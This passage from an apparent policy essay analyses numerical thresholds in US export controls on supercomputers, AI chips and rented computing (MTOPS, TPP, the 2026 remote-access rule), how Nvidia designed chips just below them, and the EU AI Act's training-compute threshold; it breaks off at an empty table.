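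Computer makers did lobby over MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that industry groups warned Congress that foreign competitors would make the sales American companies lost. Some groups wanted a higher limit and others wanted no MTOPS limit at all. They were not asking for legal certainty, since the limit was already clear. Lobbying also did not cause the measure to fail. Government experts and industry representatives both told the auditors that MTOPS was outdated, and the 70,000 figure came partly from an advisory committee with industry members. But the industry had an interest in the remedy, and the government chose to keep raising the limit. The Register (2001) reported that a GAO specialist told a Senate committee that the Clinton administration had not properly considered what the increases meant for national security.

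In 1997, Congress added some room for judgment by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping certain fast computers to countries of concern. If any of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. BIS replaced MTOPS with another measure of speed in 2006 and used a similar notification procedure for AI chips in 2023.

### The October 2022 test

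In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, that it needed a license to sell its A100 and its forthcoming H100 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this a general rule on October 7 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

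A chip needed a license for China if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100 scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second, so BIS had evidently set the thresholds just low enough to cover it.

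The second condition was a sensible way to keep video game graphics cards out of a rule about military computing. Engineers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so a chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. Gaming cards calculate quickly, but their connections are slower.

It also made the rule easy for chip designers to avoid, because a chip that missed either condition was not covered. In November Nvidia announced the A800, which had the A100's processor but connections of 400 GB/s. A spokesperson said that it met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. Programmability mattered because the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the transfer rate, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia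 then made a similar version of the H100, the H800, with connections of 400 GB/s instead of 900.

The slower connections lengthen training runs by an amount that depends on how much data the chips exchange. If a run on A100s spends 20 per cent of its time exchanging data and the rest calculating, it would take 10 per cent longer on A800s, where the exchange takes one and a half times as long. A run with the same split on H100s would take 25 per cent longer on H800s, where the exchange takes 2.25 times as long. But the H800 could do arithmetic more than three times as fast as the A100, so a Chinese company could legally buy a chip that was better for many purposes than the restricted A100.

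Engineers can also reorganise the work so that chips exchange less data. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model close to the leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a clear case of gaming, since Nvidia obeyed the rule exactly but the risk that had worried BIS largely remained.

Biren Technology, a Chinese start-up, tried something similar with less success. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured its BR100 chip. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so TSMC risked breaking US law if it supplied a chip above the threshold. The *Financial Times* reported that Biren changed the transfer rate on its website from 640 GB/s to 576. Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren, although TSMC had not decided whether the chip met the threshold.

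TSMC's caution shows that a clear threshold can still leave a company uncertain whether a chip is legal to make. The limit was clearly 600 gigabytes per second, but a new figure on a website did not prove what the chip could do, and TSMC would face the penalty if the figure was wrong. In October 2023 BIS put Biren on its Entity List, which names companies that cannot receive most American technology without a license, and the BR100's transfer rate no longer mattered.

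BIS later addressed the manufacturers' difficulty with a rebuttable presumption. Since January 2025, a factory has had to presume that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if, for instance, an approved packaging company attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A factory that does not know its customer's final product now has a default to follow and a list of the evidence that will overcome it.

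### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its 2022 test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The agency explained that some chips below the thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It removed the transfer rate from the definition, so slower connections no longer helped keep a chip outside the controls.

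The new rule measures speed by *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist mostly of these operations. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately.

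The bit length adjusts for precision. A chip can work faster if it uses fewer digits, so its quoted speed depends on the precision the manufacturer chooses. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts. The rule excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

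*Performance density* is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the logic that uses modern, three-dimensional transistors. The A100 measures 826 mm², so its density is

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-center chip falls in the strictest category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The A100 meets both tests.

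BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, much as they had replaced supercomputers with clusters in the 1990s. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 mm². A chip with a quarter of that design would have a TPP of about 3,950, well under the 4,800 threshold, and four of them would match the H100's total. But each would have the same density as the H100, 19.4, which is more than three times the limit, so it would still need a license.

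Under these tests the A800 and H800 needed licenses, as did the chips Nvidia had derived them from. The rule was due to take effect in November 2023, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia to apply it immediately to its most powerful data-center products.

BIS also expected companies to design chips just below the new threshold, and it created a second category for them. The category covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. An exporter could ship these chips to China under a license exception, but had to notify BIS first and wait 25 days while the agency and other departments judged the risk. If they objected, the exporter could not use the exception.

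For chips that companies neither design nor market for data centers, only the 4,800 line applies. This again excludes most gaming cards, but it makes a chip's legal treatment depend partly on how the manufacturer describes it. Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300. For China, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, which had fewer working processing units and a TPP of about 4,700.

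### The next chips below the line

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo publicly warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that Chinese customers could use it for AI, she would "control it the very next day". By then Nvidia was already preparing three more data-center chips for China, each just under a different limit.

- The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, where 2,400 would have triggered the notification duty.
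- The L20 had a density of about 3.14, where the limit was 3.2.
- The L2 had a TPP of 1,544, where the limit was 1,600.

The bunching model predicts this kind of cluster. The notification duty was meant to catch chips close to the main threshold, but Nvidia also moved its products below the threshold for notification.

The H20 was the most important of the three. The table gives approximate figures for it and Nvidia's other main AI chips, including the H200, a later version of the H100 with faster memory.

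| Chip | TPP | Density | Connections to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed, which the 2023 rule measured, and restored the fast connections between chips, which the rule no longer measured. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had, because neither version of the rule limited memory bandwidth.

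Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, and it matters most when people use a finished model. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text, and the chip has to read the model's stored parameters for each piece. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and an H100 reads 3,350. If the parameters occupy 70 gigabytes, an H20 serving one user can produce at most 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 pieces a second, and an H100 at most 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48. By this measure the legal H20 was about a fifth faster than the controlled H100. When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more and the H100 regains its advantage.

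Training depends far more on arithmetic, and a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. The density limit also made the H20 expensive to produce. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 must cover more than 740 mm² to keep its density below 3.2. At the H100's density, a chip with the same TPP would cover about 122 mm². Nvidia in effect used a full-sized processor with most of its capacity switched off. For the A800, it only had to slow the connections between chips, and its customers lost little performance.

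The 2023 rule therefore served its purpose considerably better than the 2022 test did. BIS wrote that it was revising the limits to make sure they covered chips for AI training, and the H20 was a poor training chip. But BIS was also concerned about the military use of finished models, and the H20 was well suited to running them. Running models became even more important over the next two years, as developers built models that reason at length before they answer.

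The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, sixteen months after Raimondo warned of next-day controls and under a different president. It told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connections to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders that it could no longer use. In August the government began granting licenses for the H20.

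A letter of this kind lets the government react quickly to a redesigned chip. It also undermines the certainty that published thresholds offer, because a company can keep its chips below all of them and still lose its market.

### What the companies asked for

Chip companies cannot have brought about these thresholds by asking for certainty in public comments in 2022, because BIS published its test as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency invites comments. Thea Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, said at a public briefing that the sixty-day comment period began on October 13, when the rule formally appeared. She had already received more than a hundred written questions about it.

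When companies complained that BIS had acted without first seeking public comments, it replied that national security required speed and that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. BIS did consult its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry, before it wrote the rule. Their advice could have influenced the test, but BIS has not described what they recommended.

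After the rule took effect, BIS received 43 responsive comments on 78 topics, and many asked for clarity. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that other companies would stop lawful exports out of caution. Another pointed out that the speed test depended on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry used inconsistently. Others asked for a formula or a manual explaining the calculation.

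BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered compiling a guide but chose to rewrite the test, and it worked closely with one of its advisory committees on the definition of TPP. This only partly fits the industry-pressure thesis. Companies asked for certainty and the agency responded with a simpler number, but that number was harder to game, when under the thesis it should have been easier. The same revision brought the A800 and H800 under control. The simplification did not create the gap that Nvidia used for the H20 either, since a chip with so little processing power would have been uncontrolled under the 2022 test too.

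BIS's reasons for dropping the transfer rate are less clear. It attributed the tightening as a whole to press and other open reporting, public comments and intelligence, but did not say which of these led it to drop that condition. It even told a commenter who wanted a clearer definition of the transfer rate that the revised entry retained the rate, although the new text does not contain it. The commenters were probably not all exporters, since some praised the controls or pointed out loopholes.

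Industry asked more clearly for a bright line in January 2024. BIS had found that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, so the 2023 rule also applied to any company that was "headquartered" in China, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the chips were going. The rule did not define "headquartered". The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, asked whether BIS meant "a simple, objective test" such as the place of incorporation, or a subjective one that weighed several factors. The association preferred the objective test, and wanted the word to refer to companies organised under the laws of China or the other listed countries.

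Exporters have good reasons to want such a test, since they may have to check thousands of customers, and a customer can move its headquarters without notice. The association also asked whether exporters could rely on a customer's website and whether they would have to recheck periodically. A place of incorporation, by contrast, usually appears in a public register.

Place of incorporation is also a very poor proxy for control. Alibaba and Tencent run their businesses from China, but their parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Read literally, the association's definition could have left a Singapore subsidiary of either company outside the rule. A company without such a structure could create one with a few documents, at far less cost than redesigning a chip. Nothing in the association's letter indicates that it wanted this result. BIS was still using the word "headquartered"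 in its rules in January 2026, so it had not adopted the test exporters preferred.

In the same letter, the association asked for looser controls as well as clearer rules. It wanted BIS to exempt chips that anybody could buy over the counter. It objected that the notification procedure was in practice a new license requirement, and that exporters had to guess how it would work because BIS had not settled the review process when it published the rule. It also wanted to extend the procedure to data-center chips with a TPP below 4,800 but a density of 5.92 or more, which would have let exporters ship them without a license unless officials objected. The association argued that there was no logical reason to exclude these chips, but BIS had already explained that a buyer could combine small, dense chips to match a large one.

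### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A legal analysis on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish, says this rule implements the policy Trump announced.

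An exporter still needs a license to sell these chips to China. BIS used to review applications under a presumption of denial. It now considers them individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and if the exporter meets other conditions. The H200 is well within both limits, and the MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, is just within them. As in 2022, BIS seems to have chosen its numbers to fit products that already existed.

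The 2026 limits include memory bandwidth, which the government had previously controlled only by letter. Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a license only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid this for the A100 by reducing one figure. Under the 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for individual review only if it is below both limits, so reducing one figure is not enough if the other is still too high.

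Several of the conditions would make it difficult to sell a chip designed for China. According to the rule's summary, the chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States, so a chip with no US sales would have a limit of zero. An exporter must also explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch. Nvidia would have had difficulty meeting each of these conditions for the A800 and H20, which it made for the Chinese market.

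BIS also changed who measures the chip. Under the 2023 rule, a chip's speed is the highest one its manufacturer claims in its own literature. The new rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale, to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and connection speed, so a company can't meet this condition by changing its published figures.

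The remaining conditions cannot be checked by examining the chip. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. The buyer must screen remote users of the chips, an issue BIS had already raised in its 2023 rule, which asked cloud providers to comment on possible requirements to identify their customers. Officials then decide whether to approve the sale.

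The threshold matters less under this arrangement than it did in 2022. Companies could freely sell China chips below the 2022 line, so they had a strong incentive to design them. A chip below the 2026 limits only qualifies for case-by-case review, and regulators may still refuse the export. Because the benefit of staying below the limits is smaller and less certain, companies have less reason to design chips around them.

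BIS expected the new policy to add about a hundred applications a year, and one application can cover a large number of chips. By Kaplow's reasoning, individual review should be affordable at this scale.

The 2026 rule loosened the controls by opening the way for sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 that the government had tried to keep from China since 2022. BIS justified the change by citing the benefits of American leadership in AI, and did not argue that these chips had become less dangerous. The government had also raised the MTOPS limit as faster machines came onto the market, but in the 1990s it could point to comparable computers from foreign suppliers. Nvidia's management had argued publicly that the controls were driving Chinese customers to domestic chips, and the new policy gave the company much of what it wanted. If industry pressure helped produce the policy,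 the companies gained sales but also made the law less predictable.

The Semiconductor Industry Association had described that drawback two years earlier, when it complained that BIS granted licenses unevenly. It wrote that companies could find out whether the agency would approve a particular product only through rumors and their own market research. It recommended that BIS publish a register of granted licenses by product type and main features, and that it speed up applications for comparable products once one competitor had received a license. The register would let exporters see how officials were using their discretion, without giving chip designers another numerical threshold to design around.

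## The 2026 US rule on rented computing power

The chip controls applied to shipments, but a company can use a chip without receiving it. A Chinese developer that could not import an H100 could rent time on one in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and get back a trained model.

BIS had itself left this route open, at a time when nobody was renting out thousands of chips to train language models. In January 2009 it advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it took the same view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley Rein.

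The headquarters requirement in the 2023 chip rule covered Chinese companies that bought chips, but not a Malaysian firm that bought chips and rented them to Chinese customers.

Even the headquarters requirement then became uncertain. In January 2025 the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide license system for advanced chips, and it moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into that system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS later received questions about whether the headquarters requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, stated that it did, wherever the Chinese company's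 subsidiary was located. The guidance did not explain what makes a place a company's headquarters, a question the Semiconductor Industry Association had asked in 2024.

The Diffusion Rule had bright lines. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, one provision required certain buyers to promise not to transfer chips, or rent out access to them, outside a list of approved countries. BIS had to receive the promise in advance if the chips in a shipment had a combined total processing performance (TPP, the controls' measure of speed) above 253,000,000. Industry and allied governments still protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that exporters could not tell which parts of the rule remained in force after the announcement of May 2025. This uncertainty lasted eighteen months, until BIS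 formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

### What the November rule requires

The repeal came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19 and also covers rented computing. The rule regulates the chips and does not classify renting out a computer as an export. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or transfers one abroad, needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Officials review each application individually.

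"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual scores. BIS counts the total at a single data center or across "linked data centers".

The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. If an operator bought chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, the change of use requires a license, even if the operator took no part in the original export. Operators already providing such a service have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until January 19, so an operator that objects to the threshold will probably have to apply before it learns whether BIS will change the threshold.

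The rule exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The definition excludes any system that generates text, images or software, even if it also makes recommendations. But the same chips can run both kinds of system, so an operator needs some way to check what its customer is running.

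Under the rule, exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that Megaspeed made deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Smuggling chips was already illegal, but renting them out usually was not.

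### Where the threshold falls

Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second when it does not skip zeros, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The number of H200s at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

An operator can therefore provide a Chinese customer with at most 757 of them without a license. The number depends heavily on the chip. The B200 in this table is a later Nvidia product.

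| Chip | TPP | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A chip exactly at the 4,800 control line | 4,800 | 2,501 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |

The Japanese news report *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (日本時事新聞, 2026) points out that the threshold equals exactly 2,500 chips at the 4,800 line. That may be where the number came from. BIS describes the threshold as a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models", where "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a presidential order substituted for AI. This description would fit a limit of six million or twenty-four million equally well.

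How much computing a customer could do below the limit depends on how long it is willing to wait, because TPP measures speed, not total work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, or roughly 57 days on its cluster of 2,048 H800s. H800s have the same TPP as H200s, so that cluster was about 2.7 times the threshold. On 757 H200s, the same run would take about five months. V3 is an old model by now, and a run twenty times as large would take more than eight years. The threshold therefore barely hinders a developer willing to spend months training a model of V3's scale, but it is a serious obstacle to training a much larger one.

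An absolute limit has a clear advantage over the test that BIS says its older rules already contained, because it depends on how much computing power a Chinese company rents, not on its share of the data center. According to 日本時事新聞, BIS says the older rules applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of a data center's computing power. That test covers a site that rents 250 of its 400 H200s to a Chinese company, but not one that rents out 10,000 of its 100,000, although the second site supplies forty times as much. An operator could also avoid the test by adding other customers. Under the new threshold, the large site is about thirteen times over the limit and the small one is well below it.

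Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 had some reason to think renting was lawful whatever share the customer used. If BIS is right, some past sales of chips to such data centers broke the law.

### Splitting the work between sites

A Chinese company that wanted 3,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 47.5 million, could rent 750 at each of four data centers. Each group would score 11,874,000, just below the limit. If BIS could look only at single sites, the company could rent all 3,000 without any operator needing a license. Buyers of supercomputers made the same substitution in the 1990s.

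The test for linked data centers is meant to prevent this. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole, and digital links are enough for sites to count as linked. If the four sites work this way, BIS adds up their totals, which come to almost four times the permitted amount.

The test works best against a company that wants to train one large model, because connecting the sites well enough to do this would probably count as linking them. But DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets groups of chips in different places train one model while exchanging updates hundreds of times less often than standard methods. If a customer sent those updates itself over the ordinary internet, the operators might share nothing with one another, and it is debatable whether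 their facilities would form a unified whole.

Running a finished model requires no link between the sites. The company can put a copy at each of the four sites and send a quarter of its users to each, and together they will serve as many people as a single site with 3,000 chips. BIS wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, but a customer loses almost nothing by splitting the work of running them across sites.

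The rule has another gap for chips below the older thresholds, such as the H20. It covers only chips and servers that the control list already classifies as advanced, so a data center could apparently rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies for running models without being covered by the rule.

Lawyers have begun to advise operators about the aggregation test. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies with several sites assess whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves customers from China and the other listed places from the computing that serves everyone else. Separation can achieve what BIS wants, since an operator that reserves 700 H200s for Chinese customers, with no route to its other machines, has limited what those customers can use. But an operator could also reserve 700 at each of four unconnected sites and rent all 2,800, nearly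 four times the threshold, to the same customer, perhaps without needing a license.

This is still a prediction, because the rule is only weeks old and the public responses are legal advice and official statements, not reports that operators have rearranged their data centers. But the renting that led to the rule did happen. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had used for years.

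### What an operator can check

Only the threshold is a pure rule, because an operator can look up the TPP of each chip and add the figures. The headquarters test resembles a rule and gives an obvious answer for most customers, but a company that has moved its management abroad may be a difficult case. BIS also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate whether anyone from the listed places owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association preferred a test based on the place of incorporation in a public register, which would not reveal such ownership or control.

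The other main conditions are closer to standards. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. What counts as a high probability depends on the evidence in each sale. Deciding whether sites operate as a unified whole may also require judgment, since most cloud companies connect their sites for some purposes but not others.

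The rule also covers computing that a data center provides "for" a Chinese company through an intermediary. If a Singapore firm rents 1,000 H200s and the operator knows the firm is training a model on behalf of a Chinese developer, those chips count. This blocks an obvious workaround, but it makes the operator responsible for learning about its customers' customers.

According to 日本時事新聞, BIS estimates that the rule will add about 970 reports a year and 440 hours of paperwork, or 27 minutes a report. Tracing the owners of every large customer will take much longer. In Kaplow's terms, the threshold takes little work to apply, unlike the standards around it. The threshold saves many operators this work, because one with only a hundred H200s cannot reach 12,000,000 and, unless it belongs to a larger network, need not investigate whether its customers push it over the limit.

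### Who wanted a threshold

There is little sign that companies obtained this number by asking for certainty. Commerce issued the rule, like the 2022 chip controls, without first inviting comments. BIS (2026) announced in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed that it be issued. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Companies may still have lobbied the White House or the Treasury in private. But the government had its own reason to want some minimum, since without one the rule would have required a license even for a single chip that a Chinese start-up rented for an afternoon.

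The origin of the rebuttable presumption for chip factories fits the industry-pressure thesis better than its later history does. The presumption dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which the agency issued "in response to requests from the public", so companies asked for clearer procedures and got them. Less than two years later, the November 2026 rule removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption for chip designers based in countries that need a license.

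Governments in Southeast Asia, where much of the rented capacity is, have responded cautiously. Singapore's ministries are consulting the affected companies (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that he expects demand for AI computing to fall at both existing and new data centers in the region (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026). A fall in demand would show that the rule had reduced renting in those countries, though customers might have moved to data centers elsewhere.

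Companies can first formally ask for more certainty during the comment period, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as the main subjects to raise. Operators have a fair reason to want a precise definition of "linked", because they cannot easily plan a network without one. BIS could define it by listing technical features, such as shared storage or a connection above a certain speed. But an operator could then remove those features and keep renting to the same customer at several sites. The change would make little difference to a customer that only runs finished models.

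## The EU AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models

The American rules measure chip speed because they control who may use the chips. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, regulates the models trained on those chips. It sorts models by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which a developer running 10,000 Nvidia H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed would reach in about 29 days.

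The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer may argue that it does not, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, may put a model below the threshold in the same class. In principle, this design corrects both errors that a fixed threshold can produce, which are including models that don't pose systemic risk and missing models that do.

### How Articles 51 and 52 work

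The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The company that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties are separate from the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring.

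The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of July 2026, sets out two ways a model can be classed as having systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10²⁵ presumption applies to this route. The second is for the Commission to decide, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists among these criteria the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. Another criterion is impact on the market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

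According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can fall due before training ends. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider carries the burden of proof, and the heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Promised safeguards do not help the provider's case because, in the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

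A provider that stays below 10²⁵ floating-point operations is still legally exposed, because a model that matches the best in the world has high-impact capabilities whatever its training compute. But according to the guidelines, only crossing the threshold, or making a very large modification to a model that already has systemic risk, currently triggers the duty to notify the Commission. Until the Commission adopts other tests, such as benchmark scores, a provider below the threshold has little reason to report itself.

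The threshold will also match the definition less well over time. The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ until it is amended. The Commission can amend it itself through a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

### How the number entered the Act

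The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament proposed duties for all such models, then called "foundation models", with no computing threshold. That autumn the Spanish government, which chaired the Council of member states, proposed a gradual approach with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

Germany, France and Italy rejected this in November and argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were both young firms trying to catch up with OpenAI. The Commission then drafted a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. The negotiators left the subject until late. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) shows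 that compromise texts on nine other topics went out first, and those on foundation models and two more topics followed separately before the final session.

That session began on December 6, 2023, and the negotiators provisionally settled the issue within its first 22 hours. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the result was close to the Commission's compromise. On December 7, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed the news site Euractiv's description of the text, which included an "automatic categorisation" of models above 10²⁵ FLOP as systemic and a new annex for designating other models. Under the final Act, models above the threshold are presumed to be systemic, but a provider can contest the presumption. Either the negotiators softened the rule afterwards, or the reporters simplified it.

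This history only partly supports the industry-pressure thesis. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the topic as one of the "most contentious and heavily lobbied" in the negotiations, and traces the deal to proposals by the Commission and the Spanish presidency. The companies' allies wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, and there is no sign that they asked for a numerical threshold. But a high threshold limited the burden on them. In December 2023, only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini were thought to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so the heavier duties applied to no European developer. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) objected on December 9, the day after the final political agreement, that even models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP posed safety and cybersecurity risks too serious for self-regulation.

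The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the computing threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 111*) adds that people may understand a model's full capabilities only after its release. Developers know the amount of compute earlier because they have to budget for it. The same recital calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations" and provides that the Commission should supplement the threshold with benchmarks and adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve.

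### What changed after the 2025 consultation

The Act sets a compute threshold for systemic risk but none for general-purpose models as a whole, so thousands of smaller companies could not easily tell whether their models were "general-purpose". In April 2025 the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, proposed a draft threshold in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). It would presume that any model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training took more than 10²² FLOP. The office called training compute an imperfect proxy but "currently the best metric for legal certainty".

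The AI Office was unusually open about choosing a proxy for the sake of certainty. It made the choice before the consultation, on the grounds that nobody could list every task a general-purpose model must perform, benchmarks were too immature, and many small firms would have to run the check themselves.

The test is easy to run. For many language models, the guidelines allow a provider to estimate training compute as

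*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens comes to about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Unlike the American chip controls, the guidelines count every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by calculating with fewer digits.

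The final version of July 2025 differed from the draft in several ways.

| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
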